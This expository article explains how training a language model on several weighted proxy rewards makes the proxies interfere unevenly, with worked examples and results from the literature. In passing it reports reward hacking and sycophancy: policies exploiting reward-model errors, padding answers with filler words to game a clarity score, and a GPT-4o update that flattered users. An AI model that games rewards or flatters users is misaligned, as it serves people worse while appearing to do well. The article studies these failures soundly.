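# Interference and Asymmetry Among Jointly Optimized Proxy Objectives

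## What a bundle of proxies is and how a model is trained on it

In machine learning, a *proxy objective*, or proxy, is a measurable score that developers optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, developers who want helpful answers can score each answer by its word count, or by the rating that a second model, trained on human ratings, predicts a person would give it. Developers of language models usually have several goals, so they train on several proxies at once and give each a weight. The proxies and their weights make up a *bundle*. The proxies in a bundle partly overlap, and training that raises one usually raises or lowers the others by unequal amounts.

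### Reinforcement learning on a single score

Much of the training method comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* on those choices. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

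The reward model's score is already a proxy. According to Lambert, even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use. Other scores don't need a learned model. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with a reference answer, or run code against a set of tests. Bundles often include both kinds of score.

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Mathematically it is a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, where θ stands for the model's parameters. A *policy-gradient update* changes the parameters in proportion to

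A(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable. The factor A is the *advantage*: how much better y scored than the average response to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less so, and a response of exactly average score contributes nothing. Several common algorithms estimate the average by sampling a handful of responses to each prompt and taking their mean score. (Some also divide by the spread of scores within the group, which changes how much each proxy counts.)

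This procedure pushes the policy wherever the score is high, including toward text that the original model would never have written. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution. The developers maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two distributions agree. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small β lets it chase reward, though Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty entirely.

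### From several scores to one

A policy-gradient update needs one number per response, so a developer with several proxies r_1, r_2 and so on has to combine them. This step is *scalarization*, and the simplest version is a weighted sum:

s(x, y) = Σ_j λ_j r_j(x, y)

Here λ_j is the weight on proxy j, and s is the *scalarized score*. Alternatives include multiplying the scores, so that one very low score sharply lowers the product, and ranking the objectives in strict order of priority (Paunova, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*).

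Developers sometimes add a proxy only to close a loophole in another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), the main reward, with a weight of 1.5, measures how similar the model's output is in meaning to a reference text. Because the similarity measure works across languages, output that mixes languages could score highly, so a second reward, with a weight of 1.0, checks that the output stays in one language. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) pairs an openly available reward model with a penalty on long responses. The penalty applies only to responses whose original score is positive, so the combination is not quite a weighted sum.

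One example is a model that solves math problems and should give correct, concise and clear answers. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small language models on this bundle, scoring each objective with a rule that returns 0 or 1. A response counts as correct if its final boxed answer matches the reference. It counts as concise if it has fewer tokens (word pieces) than the average response so far in training. It counts as clear if it contains a boxed answer and either two list items or two sequence words such as "first" and "then". Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had used the same three objectives with three sets of weights: one that favored accuracy, one that weighted all three equally, and one that favored conciseness and clarity.

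Suppose the policy writes four responses to one problem. The table gives invented scores for them and each response's advantage under those three weightings, in the order correct, concise, clear.

| Response | Correct | Concise | Clear | Advantage (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Advantage (equal weights) | Advantage (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, long, in steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
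| B: right, short, no steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| C: wrong, short, in steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| D: wrong, long, no steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With half the weight on correctness, the wrong answer C has no effect on the policy. Equal weights reinforce C as strongly as the two right answers, and the last set of weights reinforces it twice as strongly. All three weightings still raise accuracy on this batch because they suppress D, which is also wrong.

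### Two kinds of bundle

A developer may want a model's replies to be correct, concise and clear, but these are different goals, and there is no reason to expect them to align. Paunova gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that should answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty, keep its replies short and use the company's tone. A thorough explanation may be the most helpful reply and still be too long. The classic example of goals that can conflict is helpfulness and harmlessness.

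A bundle can also consist of several imperfect measures of the same goal. The usual case is an *ensemble*: developers train several reward models for one target and combine their scores, often by averaging. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that judge j gives to a response as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

where q is the true quality of the response, b_j is a constant offset for that judge on that prompt, and e_j is the judge's error on that particular response. The offset lifts every response to a prompt equally, so it has no influence on which response wins. The error does, and a policy can exploit it. Averaging shrinks the errors that judges make independently and leaves untouched the errors they share. Early experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always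 did better than a single reward model.

The proxies in both kinds of bundle are correlated but distinct, though for different reasons. The members of an ensemble correlate because every score contains the same q, and they differ because each has its own errors. But developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that such members may develop correlated errors. In that case, their agreement comes partly from these errors and not only from q.

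Proxies for different goals have no common q. They correlate because of the responses the policy happens to write. If the policy gets more problems right when it works in numbered steps, correctness and clarity will rise together while that habit lasts. The correlation can weaken or reverse as training changes the policy's style.

When two members of an ensemble disagree about which of two responses is better, at least one of them is wrong, but when a response scores high on correctness and low on conciseness, both scores may be accurate.

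### Interference and asymmetry

*Cross-objective interference* occurs when one objective declines during joint training while another improves. The four responses in the table can produce it under the last set of weights. Once the policy has stopped writing responses like D, the average score of the remaining three rises to 0.67. The advantages of A and B drop to −0.04 and that of C becomes +0.08, so the next update makes both right answers less likely and the wrong one more likely. For small updates, the covariance between correctness and the scalarized score across the policy's own responses determines whether correctness rises or falls. That covariance changed when the policy stopped writing responses like D, although the weights stayed the same.

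Lu and Jiang count a drop in an objective as interference only if the drop from its peak exceeds both the measurement noise and 15% of the objective's range, and some other objective improves after that peak. In one of their runs, which rewarded programs for being short as well as for working, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

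*Asymmetry* means that training on proxy A changes the score on proxy B by a different amount than training on B changes the score on A. Lu and Jiang also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one proxy at a time. Rewarding only correctness raised the clarity score from 0.03 to 0.89, while rewarding only clarity raised correctness from 0.02 to 0.13. These are changes in test score from the start of training to the end. In the clarity-only runs, correctness averaged 0.42 between steps 20 and 40 before it fell, so measuring at that stage would have shown a much larger gain in correctness.

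### Over-optimization and the Pareto front

A proxy can also stop tracking its own goal. *Over-optimization* means raising a proxy past the value at which its goal starts to get worse. That value is the *proxy point*. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does score higher on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what the developers wanted. The clarity rule above is easy to over-optimize, since a policy can add "first" and "then" throughout an explanation that no reader could follow.

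The *Pareto front* describes the best trade-offs available among several objectives. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The front consists of the outcomes that nothing dominates, so moving along it to improve one objective always worsens another. Lu and colleagues explain that a fixed weighted sum of the objectives can miss parts of the front. Suppose training could produce only three models, with accuracy and conciseness scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, but the balanced model never wins under any choice of weights, because one of the two extreme models always has a higher sum. Picking between the extreme models at random with equal probability would average 0.5 on both scores and beat the balanced model, so the problem arises only where training cannot reach such mixtures. Lu and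 colleagues argue that the relation between a language model's parameters and its scores is irregular enough for fixed weights to fall short.

Lu and Jiang point out that an update can lower one objective even when a better policy would improve all of them, so interference doesn't prove that a model has reached the Pareto front.

### Weight, proxy and goal

A claim about how much a proxy "matters" in a bundle can refer to any of three quantities. The *nominal weight* is the coefficient λ_j that the designer sets. The *movement of the proxy* is the change in its score over training. The *movement of the goal* is the change in whatever the proxy stands for. Developers can estimate the movement of the goal only with a *held-out measure*, a measurement of quality that is never used as a training reward.

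Giving a proxy more weight does not necessarily improve it more. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. The syntax score reached 0.926 with equal weights, but only 0.662 when syntax received 60% of the weight.

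Good measured scores also do not guarantee that the goal has improved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. After release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several changes were made at once and there was no controlled comparison, the effect of the new reward cannot be isolated. The episode is still relevant to Paunova's advice that highly correlated objectives, such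 as helpfulness and engagement, may not need separate treatment. User approval is often a good sign of helpfulness, but here a model could win approval while serving users worse.

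## How pressure on one proxy moves the others: the covariance rule

After a small update, a proxy rises if its covariance with the scalarized score across the policy's own responses is positive, and falls if it is negative. Lu and Jiang prove this for an idealized update. A developer can use the rule to estimate, from a sample of scored responses, which way each proxy should move next and how much of that movement comes from the other proxies.

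### Deriving the rule

Fix one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the current policy gives response y. Real training adjusts parameters, but the idealized update adjusts the probabilities themselves. It picks the new distribution q that maximizes

E_q[s(y)] − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average scalarized score. The second penalizes moving away from the current policy, whereas the usual KL penalty measures distance from the frozen starting model. A small step size η gives the second term more weight, so q stays close to p.

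To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(η s)]

The update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η s) and divides by Z so that the probabilities still sum to one. A response with zero probability stays at zero, so this step can only reweight responses the policy could already produce.

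When η is small, exp(η s) is approximately 1 + η s, and Z is approximately 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average score. Dividing one by the other gives

q(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

The difference s(y) − s̄ is the advantage. Now multiply both sides by r_m(y), the score on objective m, and sum over all responses. The average of r_m changes by η E_p[r_m (s − s̄)], and that expectation is the covariance of r_m and s:

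Δr_m = η · Cov(r_m, s) + terms of order η²

Averaging over prompts completes the proof. It requires that r_m is bounded and that the average of exp(η s) is finite, and any scores between 0 and 1 meet both conditions. If s is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one piece per proxy:

Δr_m ≈ η Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j) = η [λ_m Var(r_m) + Σ_{j≠m} λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)]

The proxy's own term, λ_m Var(r_m), is never negative when the weight is positive. A proxy can therefore fall only if the cross terms sum to a negative number larger in magnitude than its own term. A held-out measure has a weight of zero, so its change depends entirely on its covariance with the proxies in the bundle. Replacing r_m with s gives a change of η Var(s), so the scalarized score rises to first order even if some of its proxies fall.

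If training also includes a KL penalty toward the starting model, −β log(π_θ/π_ref) is added to the sum as one more score. An objective's average score can then fall because its highest-scoring responses are the ones whose probability has risen most since training began.

Only covariance within a prompt affects the idealized update, because the update compares responses to the same prompt. Hard math problems tend to draw answers that are both long and wrong, so short answers may look more accurate across a whole dataset, but that correlation has no effect on the update. A developer applying the rule therefore has to compute the covariance for each prompt and then average.

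The covariance also depends on the current policy. In the earlier four-response example, under the last set of weights, the covariance between correctness and the scalarized score falls from +0.06 to −0.03 once the policy stops writing response D.

### Three proxies and one changed weight

Suppose a bundle contains three proxies, A, B and C. Across the policy's responses to a prompt, A has a standard deviation of 2, and B and C each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between A and B, −0.3 between A and C, and zero between B and C. Multiplying each correlation by the two standard deviations gives covariances of 1, −0.6 and 0. The variances are 4, 1 and 1. With η = 0.1, the rule gives these changes in the average scores:

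| Proxy | Own term, all weights 1 | Cross terms | Total | Own term, A's weight doubled | Cross terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.04 | **+0.44** | +0.80 | +0.04 | **+0.84** |
| B | +0.10 | +0.10 | **+0.20** | +0.10 | +0.20 | **+0.30** |
| C | +0.10 | −0.06 | **+0.04** | +0.10 | −0.12 | **−0.02** |

Doubling A's weight makes C decline, even though C's own weight hasn't changed. The decline begins once A's weight passes about 1.67. The same doubling increases B's gain by half, also with no change in B's own weight. Raising B's weight would not affect C, because the two are uncorrelated. Raising C's weight to 1.5 would turn C's decline into a gain of 0.03 and reduce A's gain from 0.84 to 0.81.

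The scalarized score rises by 0.68 with equal weights and by 1.96 with A's weight doubled, though the scales differ because A counts twice in the second run. A developer watching only this score would see steady progress in both runs and miss the problem.

If the three scores followed a joint normal distribution, the reweighting would shift the averages by exactly these amounts and leave the variances and correlations unchanged, so the next step would shift the averages by the same amounts again. But when scores can only be 0 or 1, their variance depends on their average and shrinks to zero as the average approaches 0 or 1.

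### Repeating the step with two responses

Lu and Jiang follow the covariance through many steps in a case with only two possible responses to a prompt. Objective m gives the good response a higher score than the bad one, but the scalarized score ranks them the other way round. Let p be the probability of the bad response. Each step adds η (s_bad − s_good) to the log-odds of the bad response, log(p / (1 − p)), so p climbs toward 1 and objective m sinks toward the score of the bad response. The covariance is

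p (1 − p) (r_good − r_bad) (s_good − s_bad)

which is negative for as long as both responses have some probability.

For example, suppose objective m scores the good response 1 and the bad one 0, the scalarized score of the bad response is higher by 0.5, and η is 0.2. If the bad response starts at 10%, it reaches 50% after 22 steps and 90% after another 22. The covariance is −0.045 at 10%, −0.125 at 50% and −0.045 again at 90%. A covariance close to zero can therefore mean that a bundle is harmless, that the bad response is still rare but spreading, or that it has nearly taken over.

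### Direct and indirect selection

Evolutionary biologists have used the same mathematics for decades to describe populations of organisms. The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in the average of a trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population average. The first term is the change caused by some individuals leaving more offspring than others. The second is the change in the trait between parents and their offspring.

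This becomes the covariance rule if we treat each response as a type of organism, its probability as that type's frequency, and its score r_m as a trait. Relative fitness w is then exp(η s)/Z. The first term gives the exact change in the average r_m, even for a large step. The only approximation is replacing w with 1 + η (s − s̄).

The second term is zero when the scoring rule is fixed, because each response keeps its score from one step to the next. If the rule changes during training, the covariance term alone cannot describe how the proxy changes. Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward compares each response with the running average length, so it gets stricter as responses get shorter. Every response also scores 1 before training, when there is no average to compare it with. In their run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, conciseness had a positive average covariance with the scalarized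 score but still fell from 1.0 to 0.88.

Biologists use Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, to predict how several traits change at once. The matrix G holds the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and the vector β holds the *selection gradients*, each of which measures how one trait affects fitness when the other traits are held constant. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits the predicted change in trait i into a direct response, G_ii β_i, and an indirect response, the sum of G_ij β_j over the other traits. These correspond to the own term and the cross terms in the table, with ηλ in the role of β. C falls after A's weight doubles because the indirect response of −0.12 outweighs the direct response, which is still +0.10.

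Biologists studying a wild population have to estimate β. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, set out the standard method and applied it to bugs and to house sparrows in severe weather. The covariance between a trait and relative fitness, called the selection differential, mixes direct and indirect effects. Regressing fitness on all the measured traits together separates them. In *Life history traits and phenotypic selection among sunflower crop–wild hybrids*, seedlings that emerged earlier, grew taller or had longer leaves were all more likely to survive to flowering. Only leaf length had a significant effect in the joint regression, which suggests that selection on the other two traits was indirect, through their correlation with leaf length.

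Developers of a bundle are better placed because they chose the weights, so they know the direct pressure on every proxy. But they don't know what happens inside a learned reward model. A model that gives high scores to long answers may be rewarding length itself or detail that takes up space. Regressing its score on length and detail could separate the two, but only if the developer measured both. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe this trade-off in biology. The covariance of a trait with fitness captures all direct and indirect selection on the trait but cannot separate the two. Lande's equation can separate them, but it accounts only for measured traits.

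### From the ideal step to a real optimizer

Language-model training departs from the idealized update in several ways, one of which is *clipping*. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO sample a batch of responses and make several updates from it. After the first update, the rest of the batch comes from an earlier version of the policy (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*). The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by ρ, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Clipping then limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. A token contributes nothing to the update if its advantage is positive and ρ is already above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and ρ is already below 1 − ε, where ε is commonly 0.2.

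Lu and Jiang extend the rule to this case. In the idealized setting, a clipped weight w replaces the scalarized score, and objective m changes by η Cov(r_m, w). The weight is the advantage times ρ for an unclipped token and zero for a clipped one. An objective that the full update would raise still rises under clipping if the part of the update that clipping removes is small compared with that rise. Clipping can therefore more easily reverse a predicted rise when the covariance is barely positive. In their experiments on math problems, clipping had little effect on which models showed interference.

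Clipping can still shift a policy in a consistent direction. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the effect in its title from a similar first-order expansion. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Consistent with this result, Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which clips fewer of the tokens that training is making more likely, prevented entropy from collapsing. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount produced the sharpest collapse of the settings they tried. If a proxy correlates with the variety of a model's output, a developer could therefore move it by changing a clipping threshold, without changing the weight on any proxy.

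Entropy also offers a cleaner test of the covariance rule than most proxies do. It is the average of −log π over possible next tokens, so to first order it follows the same formula:

Δh ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

In this formula, h is the entropy and Δz is the change in a token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and measured how the logits changed between successive checkpoints. After they excluded the transitions from a run that had broken down, the formula gave the correct direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases.

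Jin and colleagues ran a harder test and got a much weaker result. They computed the covariance from the advantages instead of from measured logit changes, assuming, as the theory does, that the changes follow from the advantages. This covariance correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients.

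The two tests suggest that the covariance algebra works once the change in the logits is known. The weak point is the assumption that logits move in proportion to the score. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) helps explain why the optimizer matters. Frank uses the Price equation to write learning updates in general as a force multiplied by a *metric*, plus bias and noise. The force is the slope of performance, and the metric sets how far the system moves in each direction for a given force. Under natural selection the metric is the covariance matrix of the traits, which makes Lande's equation a special case. Plain gradient descent moves equally readily in every direction of parameter space. Adam, on which AdamW is based, builds its metric from past gradients and adds momentum. The covariance rule describes a policy that changes as a population does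 under selection, and a network trained with AdamW only approximates that.

### Does the sign of the covariance predict the outcome?

Lu and Jiang checked the rule against their own training runs. One dataset was IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check. The bundle rewarded instruction following, conciseness, and "helpfulness", which they measured as word count divided by 150, capped at 1. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the scalarized score on about 42% of training prompts. It ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19. On the math dataset MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts showed a negative covariance for any objective, and both accuracy and clarity ended far higher than they began.

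The theorem concerns the average covariance over prompts, which was slightly positive for helpfulness. Read literally, the rule therefore implied a tiny gain, so the observed drop supports it less than it first appears to. The drop was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs.

Results from other datasets are less favorable. The table lists objectives from runs with equal weights. MBPP contains short programming tasks, PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and XSum is a summarization dataset. On XSum, coverage measures how much of a reference summary the model reproduces, and faithfulness measures how much of the model's summary appears in the reference.

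| Objective | Average covariance × 100 | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 clarity | 0.91 | 0.1% | +0.96 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 1.44 | 0.0% | +0.77 |
| XSum faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.1% | +0.64 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | −0.01 | 28.6% | +0.33 |
| IFEval helpfulness | 0.03 | 41.6% | −0.04 |
| MBPP pass rate | 0.81 | 0.0% | −0.14 |
| XSum coverage | 0.04 | 1.9% | −0.19 |

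All three objectives that declined had a positive average covariance, and the only one with a negative average improved. Counting the prompts with negative covariance would have flagged helpfulness on IFEval, but it would also have raised a false alarm on PKU-SafeRLHF and missed the two largest declines.

The size of the covariance was a better guide to when an objective would improve. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then leveled off. Its covariance averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterward. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since correctness hardly varies once a model gets nearly every answer right, which limits its covariance with any other score.

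Accuracy on MATH-500 finished well above its starting value but fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, even though the covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the rule describes a single step. Each step changes the policy and therefore the covariances that govern the next step, and the rule cannot predict the new covariances. An average over the whole run can also hide a late reversal behind large early gains. Lande's equation in evolutionary biology has the same limit. As *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* explains, it gives the change over one generation, starting from the G matrix of the ancestral population.

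However, a hidden reversal cannot explain the decline on MBPP, because the pass rate never rose above its first measurement, so there were no early gains to offset later losses. If every step had followed the rule with a constant step size, the total change would have been η times the sum of the covariances, and a positive average covariance would have meant a net gain. XSum coverage also fell from the start despite a positive average covariance, as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

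At least some steps in these two runs must therefore have departed from the rule. They may have been too large for a first-order approximation, or AdamW may have changed their direction. The cause may also be that the derivation treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that shortens the answers to one prompt can shorten the answers to others, including test prompts left out of the covariance calculation. Lu and Jiang's measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

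## Why the shifts are uneven

Because covariance is symmetric, adding δ to A's weight at any given policy changes B's next shift by ηδ Cov(A, B), and adding δ to B's weight changes A's next shift by the same amount. In the earlier three-proxy example, doubling A's weight increased B's gain by 0.10. Doubling B's weight instead would also increase A's gain by 0.10, from 0.44 to 0.54. Plain gradient steps on a network's parameters have the same property, with the inner product of the two gradients in place of the covariance.

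The symmetry applies to one small training step, measured in raw points, between two proxies. It can disappear when developers use other units, train for many steps, push a score to its ceiling, or combine several correlated proxies. In Lu and Jiang's full single-proxy runs, training on correctness raised clarity more than seven times as much as training on clarity raised correctness.

### Units and spread

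In the three-proxy example, A has a variance of 4, B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. If η is 0.1 and the developer trains on A alone, A rises by 0.4 and B by 0.1, so B rises 0.25 points for each point that A gains. Training on B alone raises both by 0.1, so A rises one point for each point that B gains. In general, training on A changes B by Cov(A, B)/Var(A) per point of A, and training on B changes A by Cov(A, B)/Var(B) per point of B. These ratios are the slopes from regressing B on A and A on B, respectively.

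Measuring each score in its own standard deviations removes the difference. When the developer trains on A, A rises by 0.2 standard deviations and B by 0.1. When the developer trains on B, B rises by 0.1 and A by 0.05. Both ratios are 0.5, the correlation between the two scores. Changing the units can also exaggerate the asymmetry. If the developer reports A on a scale ten times as large, the slopes become 0.025 and 10, though the model's behavior does not change.

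Published comparisons often use raw score gains, which don't account for how much each policy improved on its own task. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a separate policy on each of six social-reasoning environments and tested each on all six. Two of the environments, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve haggling over prices. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, a gain of 0.317, while training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502, a gain of 0.184. The Marketplace policy gained 0.664 on Marketplace itself, so its Craigslist score rose by 0.28 points for each point gained on Marketplace. Each environment also has its own prompts, whereas the covariance argument assumes that both proxies score the same responses.

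### Long optimization

Suppose the developer trains on A alone for n idealized steps of size η. Before rescaling, the steps together multiply each response's probability by exp(tA), where t = nη is the total pressure. The change in B is then exactly

ΔB = Cov(B, exp(tA)) / E[exp(tA)]

with both terms computed on the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this formula for a policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, in which case t is one divided by the penalty's coefficient. Swapping A and B gives a different expression, because only the trained proxy appears inside the exponential.

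The formula is easiest to follow when both scores are yes or no. Pressure on A multiplies the probability of every response that passes A by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. As t grows, responses that fail A become vanishingly rare, and the pass rate on B approaches P(B given A), the share of responses passing A that also pass B.

For example, suppose 90% of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmless, 50% are helpful and 42% are both. If harmlessness and helpfulness were independent, 45% would be both, so their covariance is 0.42 − 0.45 = −0.03.

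| Total pressure t | Harmless, training on harmlessness | Helpful, training on harmlessness | Helpful, training on helpfulness | Harmless, training on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.497 | 0.525 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.480 | 0.731 | 0.872 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.469 | 0.953 | 0.846 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.840 |

At t = 0.1, each objective lowers the other by 0.003. Under unlimited pressure, helpfulness falls by 0.033 to 0.42/0.90 = 0.467, and harmlessness falls by 0.06 to 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Harmlessness therefore loses more in raw points. But harmlessness could only rise by 0.10, so each point of harmlessness gained lowers helpfulness by 0.33 points, while each point of helpfulness gained lowers harmlessness by only 0.12 points. As a proportion of its starting value, each loses the same 6.7%. Which objective does more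 damage to the other depends on which of these measures one uses.

For scores that take more than two values, the next term in the expansion describes the first departure from symmetry:

ΔB = t Cov(A, B) + (t²/2) E[(A − Ā)² (B − B̄)] + …

The expectation in the second term is a *third cumulant*, which measures whether B tends to be high or low when A is far from its average in either direction. Training on B replaces it with E[(A − Ā)(B − B̄)²], and the two usually differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses a similar expansion for uncertain rewards, in which every cumulant after the second vanishes if the rewards follow a normal distribution. Similarly, two proxies with a joint normal distribution keep equal cross-effects at any pressure.

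A third cumulant can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose five equally likely responses have length scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and helpfulness scores of 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2. Both scores have an average of 3 and a variance of 2, so a difference in spread can't explain the results. Their covariance is +0.6, so a little pressure on either score raises the other. At t = 1, however, pressure on length lowers average helpfulness to 2.75, because the longest response is not very helpful, while pressure on helpfulness raises average length to 3.19. With unlimited pressure on length, only the longest response remains and helpfulness drops to 2. Unlimited pressure on helpfulness returns length to its original average of 3.

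Lu and Jiang's single-proxy runs show a similar pattern with conciseness.

| Rewarded proxy | Final correctness | Final clarity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 989 |
| Correctness | 0.54 | 0.89 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |

Rewarding correctness cut the average response by about half. Rewarding conciseness also raised correctness at first, from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.15 at step 10, but the responses kept shrinking until they were two tokens long and none were correct. Someone who measured only up to step 10 might have concluded that the two proxies help each other.

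### Ceilings

A yes/no score with average p has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when half the responses pass, 0.09 when 90% pass and about 0.01 when 99% pass. A proxy's own term in the covariance rule is its weight times its variance, so proxies that start near the middle of their range move quickly and then slow down.

If two uncorrelated proxies have equal weights, and 50% of responses pass the easy one but only 2% pass the hard one, the first small step raises the easy proxy's pass rate about 13 times as much as the hard one's. By the time the easy proxy's pass rate reaches 99%, the hard proxy's has reached 67%, and from then on the hard proxy improves faster. In this idealized case, the easy proxy's early lead does no harm.

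Real training, however, uses small samples. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and each has a 2% chance of passing the hard proxy, all eight fail in 85% of groups. The update from those groups then depends only on the easy proxy. If the easy proxy scores short answers higher, the long worked solutions that the hard proxy would have rewarded may become too rare to sample. A type of response with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. The idealized update never reduces a probability to zero, so it could still make such responses common again, but a real run may never sample another one.

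As on GSM8K, covariance shrank in Lu and Jiang's summarization run once the faithfulness score leveled off. Faithfulness climbed to 0.74 between steps 90 and 115 and then settled near 0.80. Its covariance with the scalarized score averaged 0.0084 during the climb and 0.0019 afterward. Their safety run began with almost no room to improve harmlessness, because a toxicity classifier already scored the responses 0.999. In a second version of that run, an automatic controller raised the weight on harmlessness from 0.33 to 2.25, but the score didn't change.

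Other proxies can also move a score less when it is near its ceiling, at least at first. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. They show that the rate of any yes/no behavior shifts by p(1 − p) times the difference in average exp(tr) between responses with and without the behavior, divided by the average exp(tr) over all responses. Here p is the behavior's starting rate and r is the reward. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p(1 − p) is near zero, so training barely increases its sycophancy.

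But the difference in average exp(tr) can grow exponentially with t. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, all harmless responses get the same helpfulness reward, and each harmful response scores 5 points higher. At t = 1, pressure on helpfulness multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e⁵, or about 148, and harmlessness falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Pressure on harmlessness, however strong, can lower average helpfulness by only 0.05, because there are so few harmful responses to remove. The covariance is about −0.05 in both directions. A developer who sees 99% harmlessness and almost no covariance with the reward could easily miss how far harmlessness can fall.

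### Clusters of correlated proxies

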